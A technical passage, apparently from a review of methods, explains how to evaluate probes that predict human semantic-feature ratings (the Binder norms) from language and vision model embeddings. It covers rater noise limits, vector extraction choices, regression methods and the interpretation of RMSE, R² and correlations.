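A probe cannot predict this noise for held-out words. Even if it predicted every shared judgment exactly, its expected RMSE would be about 0.28, which is the noise floor. For a less accurate probe, the two kinds of error add up as squares:

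RMSE² = (error against the shared judgment)² + s²/n

An RMSE of 0.70 would therefore mean an error of 0.64 against the shared judgment, so little of the error would come from noise. At an RMSE of 0.35, noise would account for almost two thirds of the squared error.

The assumed value of 1.5 for s is roughly in line with measurements. Kolling and colleagues estimated from their ratings of words without context that the mean of eight raters had a noise variance of 0.36. Multiplying by 8 gives a variance of 2.88 for single ratings, so s was about 1.7. With this value, the floor for the Binder ratings would be 0.32.

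Kolling and colleagues, though, chose equal numbers of low, middling and high ratings, whereas most of the Binder ratings are low. Raters can't disagree much when their average rating is close to 0. On a scale from 0 to 6, ratings with a mean of m have a variance of at most m(6 − m). For a mean of 0.1, this limits s to 0.77 and the noise to about 0.14, so the floor is lower for attributes on which most words score near zero.

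The errors in different cells are not independent either. In each session, a worker rated one word on all the attributes, so a worker who favoured high numbers raised that word's entire row slightly. The average worker completed 9.4 sessions and so affected several rows. Averaging a probe's results over the 65 attributes therefore removes less noise than it would if a separate sample of workers had rated each attribute.

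### A second group of raters

The noise floor accounts only for variation in which people took part. Ratings from another study, with different people and a different procedure, can differ much more. For the 323 word-attribute pairs that Kolling and colleagues tested, the mean squared difference between their human ratings and Binder's was 1.45, which is an RMSE of 1.20 points.

Rater noise explains only part of this. Noise in the new means contributes 0.36 to the squared difference, and noise in Binder's means, which have more raters, contributes about 0.10 if individuals disagreed equally in both studies. The new ratings were also 0.38 points higher on average, which adds 0.15. More than half of the squared difference remains. Differences in procedure may explain some of it, since Binder's raters saw the word in a sentence and answered every question about it, while the new raters saw it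 alone and judged about a dozen pairs in all. The mix of pairs probably matters too, because middling ratings allow more disagreement than the near-zero ratings that make up most of the Binder table.

A probe could therefore come closer to Binder's ratings than a second group of people does. Its training data come from the same study, so it can learn patterns specific to that study, such as a general tendency towards lower ratings. A closer match wouldn't mean that the probe understood the words better than the second group did.

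### Deriving the noise ceiling

Noise from disagreement among raters also limits the correlation that even a perfect predictor could reach with the mean ratings. This limit is called the noise ceiling.

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the choice of raters. If v is the variance of the shared judgments and s² is the variance between raters of the same item, the reliability of a single rating is R₁ = v/(v + s²). This is also the expected correlation between two individual raters. Kolling and colleagues estimated it with the intraclass correlation (ICC) and found 0.40 for words without context.

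Averaging over n raters divides the noise variance by n, so the reliability of the mean is Rₙ = v/(v + s²/n). Rewriting this in terms of R₁ gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

Rₙ = nR₁ / (1 + (n − 1)R₁)

For eight raters, this is 3.2/3.8 ≈ 0.84, the value that Kolling and colleagues report. It is the expected correlation between the mean ratings of two separate groups of eight. A perfect predictor would correlate more strongly with one group's means than a second group would, because its predictions contain no noise. Its expected correlation is the square root of the reliability, √0.84 ≈ 0.92.

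The same formula gives a rough ceiling for the Binder ratings. The table below extends the calculation to other numbers of raters and adds the noise floor for both values of s:

| Raters per word | Reliability of the mean | Noise ceiling | Noise floor if s = 1.5 | Noise floor if s = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 17 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
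| 28.6 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 33 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The ceiling of 0.97 assumes that Binder's raters agreed as closely as those in the later study. Kolling and colleagues found less agreement when they put the words into sentences designed to strengthen or weaken an association, with single-rater reliabilities of 0.24 and 0.27. Even the lower figure would give a ceiling of 0.95 with 28.6 raters, so rater noise is unlikely to explain why a probe's correlation reaches only, say, 0.7.

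This is an overall figure, however, for pairs drawn from 54 attributes. The ceiling for a single attribute depends on how much the words differ on it. Suppose the shared judgments of some attribute have a standard deviation of only 0.3 among the 155 photographed objects, and s is 0.8. The noise floor is then 0.15, but the ceiling falls to 0.89. A probe for such an attribute could have a very low RMSE and still have an unimpressive correlation.

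### Why 0.785 is not the ceiling

A probe that predicts the average rating can do much better than a single rater, just as the mean of many ratings is more reliable than one rating. Binder and colleagues' mean correlation of 0.785 between individual raters and the group average is therefore not a ceiling on the probe's performance.

The figure also runs across the 65 attributes of one word, where obvious zeros raise the agreement, whereas an attribute-wise correlation runs across words.

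The figure of 0.785 somewhat overstates the agreement between raters. Binder and colleagues had already discarded the sessions that agreed least with the average, perhaps including those of a few honest people with unusual views. Each rater's answers also counted towards the average they were compared with, though this effect is small with nearly 30 raters. If all pairs of raters agreed equally well, comparing each person with the average of the others would lower the figure only to about 0.77.

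Under the same assumption, two individual raters would correlate at about 0.60 across a word's attributes, and the word-wise ceiling from the Spearman–Brown formula would be about 0.99. This estimate is too high because some sessions were discarded, but a word-wise correlation above 0.785 would clearly not be superhuman.

### Disagreement hidden by the means

The calculations above use a reliability estimate from another study because Binder and colleagues published only the mean ratings. With the individual ratings, a researcher could split each word's raters into two groups, correlate the two sets of means for each of the 65 attributes, and calculate a separate ceiling for each attribute. Kolling and colleagues say they did not adjust their correlations with the Binder data for noise because the individual ratings were unavailable.

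The means also don't show whether raters agreed. Suppose, as an invented example, that half the raters of "beer" gave it 6 for Pleasant and the other half gave it 0. The mean would be 3, the same as if everyone had given it 3. But when raters are divided this way, the mean matches nobody's opinion and has noise of about 0.56 points, compared with none when they all agree. Without the standard deviations, researchers can't give uncertain ratings less weight when training a probe, so both means count equally.

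### Scale and skew

Most mean ratings are close to zero. Kolling and colleagues divided Binder's ratings into three groups of similar size using cut-offs of 0.34 and 1.5, so about two thirds of the ratings are in the bottom quarter of the scale. The researchers also divided the scale itself into three equal parts and found that, for eight attributes, including Taste, Dark and Disgusted, at least one part contained fewer than eight of the 535 words.

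With such skewed data, a probe can get a fairly low RMSE by predicting a low rating for nearly every word, even if it is wrong about the few words for which the attribute matters most. Replacing predictions below 0 with 0 and those above 6 with 6 can only reduce the error, because every true mean lies in that range.

RMSE also depends on the units of the target. Dividing the ratings by 6, so that they run from 0 to 1, turns an RMSE of 0.70 into 0.12 without improving the predictions. Herasimchyk and colleagues object to squared error partly for this reason, and they use rank correlation to evaluate predictions of the Binder ratings.

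Another option is to standardise each attribute by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This can change which attribute appears better predicted. Suppose a probe has an RMSE of 0.8 for Loud, whose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6, and 0.3 for Sad, whose ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4. The error is smaller for Sad in rating points but smaller for Loud in standard deviations (0.5 versus 0.75), so the probe has captured more of the variation between words on Loud.

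When each attribute has its own least-squares probe, standardising the ratings doesn't change the predictions once they are converted back to rating points. It can change them when one model with limited capacity fits all the attributes together. Without standardising, such a model mostly fits the attributes with the widest spread, because they contribute most of the squared error. Standardising makes every attribute count equally, including those whose small differences are largely noise. In either case, the mean and standard deviation should come from the training words alone. If the ratings stay in their original units, readers can compare the RMSE directly with the 0-to-6 scale and the noise floor.

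Oneata and colleagues also tried replacing each rating with a yes or no, depending on whether it was above the attribute's median. This gives every attribute roughly as many yeses as noes and makes the scale irrelevant, but it discards a lot of information when the ratings are skewed. If the median is 0.3, words rated 0.4 and 5.8 both count as yes, while a word rated 0.2 counts as no. A different sample of raters could easily have reversed the order of the words rated 0.2 and 0.4.

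## Extracting the vectors and fitting the regression

A probe needs one vector for each rated concept, and how researchers extract it can affect the result more than which model they choose. Oneata and colleagues tried several ways of extracting vectors from one language model, Gemma 2B, and its score rose from 18.8 to 49.8. The 16 trained models in their main comparison ranged from 29.0 to 50.1 on the same scale. The regression method also matters, especially when the vectors are long and there are few words.

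### Averaging photographs

Oneata and colleagues tested whether models that learn from pictures, from text or from both encode the same properties of objects. They compared five image encoders trained without captions, five trained partly on text, and six text models, with an untrained image encoder as a baseline. They used the same kind of probe for every model.

THINGS contains more than 26,000 photographs, or about 14 per concept. An encoder that splits a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into 14-by-14-pixel patches produces 256 patch vectors, so 14 photographs yield 3,584. Oneata and colleagues took these vectors from the encoder's last layer and averaged them into one vector per concept.

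Because the probe is a weighted sum, its prediction for the average vector equals the average of its predictions for the patches. Background patches therefore count as much as patches that show the object. In the tests on listed properties, the probes for two image encoders wrongly classified the tablecloth as having four legs, probably because the photographs also showed tables.

Averaging also discards the differences between photographs. This may partly explain why the probes did worst at predicting "different sizes", a property that describes how examples of a concept vary. Averaging can't be the only reason, though, because the probes for text models also did worst on that property.

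### Extracting vectors from text

The researcher only has to look up a word's vector in a static embedding. With a transformer model, the researcher must also choose whether to enter the word alone or in sentences, and which layer and token to take the vector from. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, either a word or a piece of a word.

Oneata and colleagues tested these choices on properties that people had listed for concepts, rather than on the Binder ratings. They started from the McRae norms, dropped properties that appeared with fewer than five concepts and merged near-synonyms such as "used by soldiers" and "used by the army", which left 278 properties. They then asked GPT-4o whether each property was a common trait of each of the 1,854 THINGS concepts. This raised the number of concepts labelled as tasting good from 28 to 335. For ten properties, they checked whether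 GPT-4o confirmed the pairs people had originally listed, and it did in 94% to 100% of cases. This check could not detect properties that GPT-4o wrongly added.

The probes for these data give yes-or-no answers. Their score is based on F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the concepts that have a property and raises few false alarms. Oneata and colleagues subtracted the F1 expected from random guessing. These are the main trials with Gemma:

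| Input | Token | Layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | average of all its tokens | input table | 18.8 |
| Word with a space before it | average | input table | 32.8 |
| Ten sentences | average | 1 | 36.5 |
| Ten sentences | average | 18 (last) | 44.9 |
| Ten sentences | last token of the word | 18 | 48.8 |
| Ten sentences | last token of the word | average of 9 to 18 | 49.8 |
| 50 sentences | average | 18 | 44.4 |
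| 50 sentences avoiding the properties | average | 18 | 43.8 |

The lowest score came from entering the word without a space before it. Gemma's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, encodes a word at the start of a text differently from one that follows a space. "Aardvark" becomes "aard" and "vark" in both cases, but the two versions of "aard" are different tokens with different vectors. Words in ordinary text usually follow a space, so the model presumably learned less about the other version. Adding the space raised the score by 14 points. Without it, Gemma did little better than the untrained image encoder, which scored 15.4.

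Taking the last token helped for a different reason. In Gemma, a token's vector depends only on that token and the text before it, so the vector for "aard" can't reflect the "vark" that follows. Only the last token's vector can reflect the whole word. Tests on the Binder ratings support this explanation. In *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings*, Turton and colleagues measured R², the share of variation in the ratings that the predictions account for. With GPT-2, which also reads in one direction, the best layer reached 0.520 using the first token of each word and 0.615 using the last. With BERT, which uses the text on both sides of a token, the figures were 0.657 and 0.671.

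The best way to extract the vectors varies between models. For DeBERTa v3, which also uses the context on both sides of a word, Oneata and colleagues got a score of 31.4 from the last layer but 45.5 from the average of the input table and the first six layers. They used the last layer for all the image encoders, so some of those might also have scored higher with other layers. The comparison between language and vision models therefore depends partly on how much effort went into extracting each model's vectors.

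### Choosing the sentences

If a sentence calls thunder loud, the vector for "thunder" may contain information about loudness that came from the sentence. GPT-4o wrote the sentences for Oneata and colleagues, so knowledge from a second model could have entered the vectors. To test for this, they had GPT-4o write 50 further sentences per concept while trying to avoid mentioning the concept's properties. The score fell only from 44.4 to 43.8, which suggests that mentions of properties in the original sentences contributed little.

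The test is limited because GPT-4o could have hinted at the properties without using the phrases it was told to avoid. Those phrases also came from the McRae properties, so the sentences could still mention loudness, pain or other Binder attributes that no listed property covered.

The sentences also determine which sense of a word the vector represents. Turton and colleagues first averaged each word's vector over 250 random sentences. They then hand-picked ten sentences that used the word in the sense its ratings suggested, such as "arm" for the limb and not the weapon. With the larger version of BERT, R² at the best layer rose from 0.679 to 0.729. Most of the gain probably came from removing the wrong senses. But the researchers consulted the ratings when choosing the sentences, so they may also have favoured contexts that fitted the ratings in other ways.

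Ideally, researchers would extract each word's vector from the sentences that Binder's raters saw. Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*, note that those sentences were not released with the data, so they averaged each word's vector over 1,000 random Wikipedia sentences instead.

A researcher can also choose a different layer for each attribute. In Turton and colleagues' tests, this raised the result for the larger BERT from 0.729 to 0.741. But they chose each layer by its score on the same held-out words they used to measure the result, and with 25 options per attribute, some layers will score highest by chance. A fair test would choose the layer using only the training words.

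### Four regression methods

Once each concept has a vector, the researcher has to fit the weights. All four common methods try to make the squared error on the training words small, but they differ in how they restrict the fit:

| Method | What it minimises | What the researcher tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | Squared error | Nothing |
| Ridge regression | Squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights | The penalty λ |
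| Partial least squares | Squared error, using only k combinations of the coordinates | The number of components k |
| Small neural network | Squared error, in many small steps | Hidden units, step size and length of training |

Ridge regression penalizes large weights. With λ at 0, it is the same as ordinary least squares, and as λ grows, the predictions move towards the average rating of the training words. In the earlier example with three words, the line through "feather" and "thunder" had a slope of 2.5. Setting λ to 2 would halve the slope to 1.25. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) used ridge regression to predict 11 ratings from static word vectors. It had data for 2,859 concepts, more than 18 times as many as the 155 photographed ones.

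Partial least squares reduces the vector to k numbers, called components, and then predicts the ratings from them with an ordinary regression. The first component is a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, chosen to have a large covariance with the ratings. Covariance is large when two quantities rise and fall together and both vary widely. Each later component is chosen in the same way from what the earlier ones left unexplained. The method can fit all the attributes together, in which case they share the same components.

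A small neural network also condenses the vector into the outputs of its hidden units, and it predicts the ratings from these outputs. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and applies a nonlinear function to it, which lets the network capture relationships that a linear model cannot. But even with 20 hidden units, a network that maps 768 coordinates to 62 attributes has over 16,000 parameters to fit.

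### Tuning and overfitting

A probe overfits when it learns patterns in the training words that don't hold for new ones. Herasimchyk and colleagues argue that overfitting explains why earlier studies found partial least squares better than small networks. Both methods reduce the vector to k numbers, and without its nonlinear function, the network is a linear method closely related to partial least squares. They therefore expected the two to perform similarly once k was properly tuned. Using BERT vectors and ten-fold cross-validation, they found that the best k for the Binder ratings was about 20.

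At that setting, the average rank correlation was 0.74 for partial least squares and 0.71 for the network. The mean squared errors were 0.86 (RMSE 0.93) and 0.99 (RMSE 0.99), respectively. The methods performed similarly, with a small advantage for partial least squares.

Herasimchyk and colleagues say that earlier studies typically used between 50 and 300 components or hidden units and so overfitted. In their own results, adding components did much more harm on the McRae norms than on the Binder ratings. On the McRae norms, going from 25 to 300 components cut the squared error on the training words from 0.59 to 0.19 but raised it on held-out words from 0.67 to 0.93. On the Binder ratings, going from 20 to 50 components cut the training error from 0.49 to 0.25, while the held-out error barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.88, and for the network the held-out error did not rise. Using 50 components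 instead of 20 is therefore wasteful for the Binder ratings but does little harm.

The criticism applies to some earlier studies more than others. Chersoni and colleagues tried ten numbers of components from 10 to 100 and chose 30. Chronis and colleagues, in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, tried only 50, 100 and 300. With BERT vectors, their squared error on the Binder ratings was about 2.3 for partial least squares but between 0.8 and 0.9 for a small network, and they recommended networks for these ratings. Using too many components may have raised the partial least squares error, but it can't easily explain all of it, since Herasimchyk and colleagues got 0.88 with 50 components. The two studies extracted their BERT vectors differently, which makes the comparison less certain.

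More complex networks don't seem to help. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (Oda, Takamura and colleagues, 2026) compared a network with four hidden layers to a probe with none. Both had a final step that kept predictions between 0 and 6. The squared error on held-out words was about 0.57 for the probe and between 0.65 and 0.69 for the network. These errors are somewhat too low because they were measured after every round of training and only the lowest was reported. Someone predicting ratings for unrated words could not choose the stopping point this way.

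### Fitting 124 words with thousands of coordinates

Oneata and colleagues predicted the Binder ratings using ordinary least squares, with no penalty on the weights. They split the 155 concepts into five groups, training each probe on 124 words and testing it on the other 31. The static embeddings have 300 coordinates, several of the image encoders have 1,024, and Gemma 2B has 2,048. Each probe therefore has more weights than training words, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the training ratings perfectly.

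When several sets of weights fit the training ratings exactly, the software they used returns the minimum-norm solution, the set with the smallest sum of squares. For example, if the only training word has the vector (1, 2) and a rating of 5, and there is no constant b, the weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all predict 5 exactly. Their sums of squares are 25, 10 and 5, and the software returns (1, 2) because it has the smallest sum of any exact solution. The choice of weights affects predictions for new words. For a word with the vector (2, −1), the three sets predict 10, 5 and 0.

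In this example, the minimum-norm weights equal the training word's vector. With more training words, they are a linear combination of the training vectors, so the probe ignores any direction perpendicular to all of them. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) describes this solution as the limit of ridge regression as the penalty shrinks to zero. Using the minimum-norm solution restricts the weights mildly, but the researcher can't adjust the restriction.

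### Deriving the error for uncorrelated coordinates

A regression that fits the training words perfectly also fits their noise. How much this harms predictions for new words depends on how many coordinates the vector has. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) calculates the effect exactly for an idealised case in which the coordinates are independent and normally distributed with equal variance.

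Let n be the number of training words and p the number of coordinates, with p larger than n. Suppose each rating is

y = x·β + ε

where β is the list of true weights and ε is noise with variance σ². The noise includes disagreement among raters and anything about the rating that a weighted sum of these coordinates can't express. Stack the training vectors as the rows of a matrix X. The minimum-norm weights are then

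ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Replacing y with Xβ + ε splits the weights into two parts:

ŵ = Πβ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε

Here Πβ is the part of the true weights that lies in the span of the training vectors. The second term comes entirely from fitting the noise. Since the coordinates are independent and have variance 1, the expected squared error on a new word is σ² plus the squared distance between ŵ and β. The difference ŵ − β has two perpendicular components, so the squared distance is the sum of their squared lengths.

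The first is the part of β that the training vectors don't cover. They span n of the p dimensions, in random directions, so on average they account for a fraction n/p of β's squared length, ‖β‖². Statisticians call the remainder, ‖β‖²(1 − n/p), the bias.

The second is the noise in the weights. Its expected squared length is σ² times the sum of the n diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. The reciprocal of each entry follows a chi-squared distribution with p − n + 1 degrees of freedom, so each entry has an expected value of 1/(p − n − 1). The total is σ²·n/(p − n − 1). Putting everything together gives

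expected squared error = σ² + ‖β‖²(1 − n/p) + σ²·n/(p − n − 1)

The first term is the noise in the new word's own rating, which no probe can predict. For 124 training words, the factors in the other two are:

| Coordinates p | Added noise, n/(p − n − 1) | Missed signal, 1 − n/p |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 768 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| 1,024 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| 2,048 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Fitting the noise adds 71% of the noise variance to the squared error with 300 coordinates, and 6% with 2,048. Hastie and colleagues explain that with more coordinates, the probe can spread the same fit over more weights and keep each one smaller. But the probe also misses more of the signal, because 124 words cover a smaller share of a larger space.

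### A possible disadvantage for short vectors

Whether a longer vector gives a lower expected squared error under the formula depends on how large the noise is relative to the signal. If both have a variance of 1, the error is 2.30 with 300 coordinates and 2.00 with 2,048. If the noise variance falls to 0.25, the errors are 1.01 and 1.21. Of these two lengths, the longer gives the lower error when the noise variance is more than about 0.55 times the signal variance.

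Real vectors differ from the ideal case in ways that probably help the longer ones. Their coordinates are correlated, and much of the useful information may lie in the few directions where the vectors vary most. If so, a small number of words can be enough to estimate most of the signal. Hastie and colleagues studied a case like this, where each coordinate is a noisy measurement of a few hidden variables, and found that the error could keep falling as coordinates were added. The ideal formula clearly underestimates how well Gemma's vectors can predict the ratings. It implies that a probe with 2,048 coordinates could reduce the squared error by at most about 6%, but the RMSE for Gemma was about half that for the untrained encoder.

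Correlation between coordinates can also weaken the advantage of longer vectors. If 2,048 coordinates vary in only a few hundred directions, the added noise may be closer to the figure for 300 coordinates. The values of 0.71 and 0.06 therefore show only that vector length could affect a comparison between models even if the vectors were equally informative. They are not estimates for GloVe (a static embedding) and Gemma.

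One result fits this idea. Oneata and colleagues found a higher RMSE for GloVe than for the image encoder DINOv2, but GloVe did slightly better when the probes only classified ratings as above or below the median. Ordinary least squares could have put GloVe's 300 coordinates at a disadvantage. GloVe could also separate high from low ratings well but encode their exact size poorly. Oneata and colleagues did not test the effect of vector length, so vector length remains a possible explanation for part of the RMSE gap.

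Using the full word list would not remove the problem. With more words than coordinates, the probe captures all of the signal in the ideal case, but the added noise becomes p/(n − p − 1). For 534 training words and 300 coordinates, this is 1.29, higher than with 124 words. The formula gives an infinite expected error when the numbers of words and coordinates are equal or differ by one, because the training words then barely determine the weights and a little noise can change them enormously. The overall error may still be lower with 534 words, since no signal is lost, but ordinary least squares is a poor choice at these sizes.

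### Making comparisons between models fairer

The simplest remedy is ridge regression with a separate penalty tuned for each model and attribute. Hastie and colleagues show that for large samples with uncorrelated coordinates, ridge with the best penalty always predicts better than the minimum-norm solution. They also show that leave-one-out cross-validation can find that penalty. Tuning the penalty should therefore remove much of the added noise for short vectors.

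The best penalty can be zero when the signal lies mainly in the directions in which the vectors vary most. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) notes that it can even be negative in some problems with many coordinates. A search over penalties should therefore include values very close to zero, so that too large a penalty doesn't worsen predictions from vectors with many coordinates.

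The researcher must choose the penalty without looking at the test words. With 155 concepts, the researcher sets aside 31 words for testing, divides the other 124 into smaller groups, and uses those groups to compare penalties. The researcher then fits the probe to all 124 words with the best penalty and tests it once on the 31. Chronis and colleagues used a simpler method, training on 80% of the words, choosing settings on 10% and testing on the remaining 10%.

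Another option is to give every model the same number of coordinates. Principal component analysis can reduce each set of vectors to, say, 50 combinations of the original coordinates that preserve as much of the variation as possible. It doesn't use the ratings, so a researcher could calculate the combinations from all 1,854 THINGS concepts instead of only the 155 with Binder ratings. But it discards some information, and some models may lose more than others. To check how much the number of coordinates matters, a researcher could also take 300 random combinations of Gemma's coordinates, repeat this many times and see whether Gemma keeps its advantage over the static embeddings.

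### Which words to hold out

The choice of held-out words determines how many words the probe learns from and how much the test words differ from them. Leave-one-out holds out one word at a time, which gives the probe the most training data. It requires a separate fit for every word, but this is quick for linear methods. Utsumi used leave-one-out, and Chersoni and colleagues used it after choosing the number of components.

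With leave-one-out, a probe that learns nothing and always predicts the average rating of the training words gets a correlation of exactly −1 with the actual ratings. This happens because leaving out a word with a high rating lowers the average, and leaving out one with a low rating raises it. In the example with "feather", "duck" and "thunder", the ratings are 0, 2 and 5, and the predictions are 3.5, 2.5 and 1. A strongly negative correlation can therefore mean that a probe has learned nothing.

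With ten random folds, one fold is held out at a time and about 481 of the 535 words remain for training. Turton and colleagues used 20 folds to keep about 508 words for training, but this left only about 27 in each test fold. They averaged R² across the folds, but a fold's R² is unstable when few of its words have high ratings. Pooling the predictions for all the words and calculating one score per attribute avoids this.

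All vectors for the same word should stay in the same group, as should those from separate photographs of one concept. Otherwise, the probe could match a test word to a nearly identical training vector. Chronis and colleagues sometimes represented a word by several vectors for its different uses, and made sure that no word had vectors in both the training and test sets.

Leave-one-out and random folds both usually leave close relatives of the test word in the training set. When "trumpet" is held out, most or all of the other 19 musical instruments remain, and their ratings for Music and Loud are a good guide to its own. Whole-category folds hold out all the instruments, then all the animals, and so on. The probe then has to predict Music for instruments after training on words such as "song" or "party", if the researcher has left those in. This test is much harder, partly because few of the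 training words may have high ratings for the attribute. If the error rises, the probe may have relied on recognising instruments, or it may just have had too few examples of things associated with music. Reporting how many training words have high ratings, alongside the error, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

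## Judging whether an error is low

An RMSE means little unless it is compared with both the noise floor and a baseline, which is the error of a predictor that uses no information about individual words. An RMSE of 0.67 is small relative to a scale from 0 to 6, but if nearly all words score close to 1 on some attribute, guessing 1 every time could give an equally small error without using the model's vectors.

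### The mean baseline and R²

The mean baseline is the RMSE from predicting that every word's rating is the attribute's average over the training words. A probe with all its weights set to zero would make these predictions, since only the constant b would remain. With leave-one-out over n words, the baseline is exactly n/(n − 1) times the standard deviation (SD) of the attribute's ratings. In the earlier example with "feather", "duck" and "thunder", the baseline was 3.08 and the SD 2.05, but with 535 words the two differ by only 0.2%.

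R², the share of variation that the predictions account for, compares the probe with this baseline:

R² = 1 − (RMSE / SD)²

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a probe that does no better than predicting the average rating every time, and negative for one that does worse. It can be negative on held-out words, but not for a least-squares regression on its own training words. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* gives its range as 0 to 1, which is right only in the second case. When Chersoni and colleagues predicted the Binder ratings from vectors of random numbers, the average R² was −0.73. The regression had fitted chance patterns in the training words, which made its predictions for new words worse than the average rating.

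Unlike RMSE, R² doesn't depend on the units of the ratings. For trained word vectors, Chersoni and colleagues report mean squared errors of about 0.15, which they describe as sums over the attributes. In rating points, a sum of 0.15 over 65 attributes would mean an RMSE of about 0.05 per attribute, far below the noise in the ratings. They presumably used a different scale, so their errors aren't comparable with those of other studies. Their R² values, between 0.46 and 0.59 for trained vectors, are easier to compare, provided the other study used the same words.

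R² also differs from the squared correlation, because it falls when predictions are too high or too low overall. In the three-word example, the squared correlation is 0.89 and R² is 0.82. Adding 2 points to every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged but lowers R² to 0.35.

### A worked example

Suppose a probe predicts an attribute with an RMSE of 0.67, the average error that Oneata and colleagues report for Gemma. If the attribute has an SD of 1.0, R² is 1 − 0.67² ≈ 0.55, so the probe explains 55% of the variance. If the SD is 0.7, the same error gives an R² of 1 − (0.67/0.7)² ≈ 0.08, or only 8% of the variance.

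With the rater noise of 0.28 points assumed earlier, the probe's error against the raters' shared judgment is √(0.67² − 0.28²) ≈ 0.61. Noise also adds to the SD, so even a perfect probe could only reach an R² of 1 − (0.28/SD)². Dividing the actual R² by this limit gives the share of the predictable variance that the probe explains:

| SD of the attribute | R² at an RMSE of 0.67 | Highest possible R² | Share of predictable variance explained |
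|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.25 | 0.78 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 10% |
| 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 60% |
| 1.4 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 80% |

The share depends far more on the SD than on the exact amount of noise. For an SD of 1.0, increasing the noise from 0.28 to 0.32 raises the share only from 60% to 61%.

These SDs are hypothetical. Oneata and colleagues report neither a mean baseline nor R² for the Binder ratings, so their average error alone doesn't show how much of the variance Gemma's probes explain. A reader could easily calculate the real SDs by downloading the ratings from the Medical College of Wisconsin, selecting the 155 photographed concepts and taking the SD of each column.

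Other results allow a rough estimate of the typical SD for the full word list. A regression from BERT vectors by Herasimchyk and colleagues had a mean squared error of 0.86. If it explained 53% of the variance, as a similar regression by Chersoni and colleagues did, the average variance would be 0.86/0.47 ≈ 1.8, and the typical SD about 1.35. With the R² of 0.67 that Turton and colleagues found for the smaller BERT in *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings*, the SD would be about 1.6. The three studies extracted their vectors differently, so the true value could lie outside this range. The estimate also doesn't apply to the 155 objects, because many attributes lose their highest-scoring words in that subset.

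### Why RMSE favours attributes with little variation

Rearranging the formula for R² gives

RMSE = SD × √(1 − R²)

If a probe explains half the variance of every attribute, its RMSE for each attribute is 0.71 times that attribute's SD. The RMSE is 0.28 for an attribute with an SD of 0.4 and 1.13 for one with an SD of 1.6. Ranking the attributes by RMSE would then rank them by how much their ratings vary across words.

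This probably affects comparisons between attributes for the photographed objects. Binder and colleagues found fairly low ratings on Angry, Disgusted, Fearful and Surprised for both living things and artefacts. Ratings on the sound attributes varied much more, with high values for musical instruments and almost zero for plants. So it's unsurprising that Oneata and colleagues found the lowest RMSE for Angry and, with most models, the highest for Sound. Without the SDs, this ranking isn't evidence that the models represent anger better than sound.

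R² can rank the attributes very differently from RMSE. In one set of results from Turton and colleagues, R² across the language models ranged from 0.75 to 0.83 for Colour, but only from 0.22 to 0.39 for Dark. Dark is one of the attributes with very few words in part of the scale, so its ratings may vary little. If so, a probe could have a low RMSE for Dark and still be poor at identifying which words people associate with darkness.

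Averaging over the attributes hides the problem. Suppose 30 attributes have an SD of 0.4 and the other 35 have an SD of 1.4. Always predicting each attribute's mean would give an average RMSE of 0.94. A probe with an average RMSE of 0.67 might explain 49% of the variance of every attribute, or it might explain 59% for the 35 varied attributes and none for the other 30, and only the results for individual attributes would show which.

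An average R² gives every attribute equal weight, including those on which the words hardly differ. On such attributes R², like a correlation, can be low even for a very good probe. R² also has no lower limit, so a few very negative values can pull down the average. The median and the full list of values are therefore worth reporting too.

### Comparing across words or across attributes

Attribute-wise and word-wise correlations can lead to opposite conclusions about the same predictions. Take these invented mean ratings:

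| Word | Shape | Loud | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| trumpet | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| hammer | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| pillow | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average profile | 5 | 3 | 1 |

A predictor that gave every word the average profile in the bottom row would have word-wise correlations of 0.96 for "trumpet", 0.99 for "hammer" and 0.87 for "pillow", an average of 0.94. Yet it would predict a Loud rating of 3 for all three words, so its predictions wouldn't distinguish a trumpet from a pillow. Because its predictions for each attribute never vary, its attribute-wise correlations would be undefined, and R² would be 0 for every attribute.

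The predictor does well word-wise because some attributes have higher ratings than others for most words. Even very different concepts can have their attributes in the same order. In the Binder data, "dog" has mean ratings of 3.94 for Pleasant, 3.58 for Benefit, 2.81 for Harm and 0.71 for Unpleasant. The corresponding ratings for "love" are 5.48, 4.93, 1.76 and 0.52. Using the ratings for "dog" to predict those for "love" would give a perfect rank correlation across these four attributes.

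Any probe with a constant b can learn the average profile without using the vectors. For example, the random vectors that Chersoni and colleagues tested had an attribute-wise correlation of −0.01, as expected from vectors with no information about the words, but a word-wise correlation of 0.20. The average profile alone would probably have scored higher, because the regression added noise to it by fitting the random numbers. A word-wise correlation should therefore always appear next to the score of the average profile.

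A predictor can also have perfect attribute-wise correlations but poor word-wise correlations. This would happen if it put the words in the right order for each attribute but rated every word 4 points too low on Shape and 4 points too high on Sad. It is unlikely with a regression probe, since the constant b corrects such offsets.

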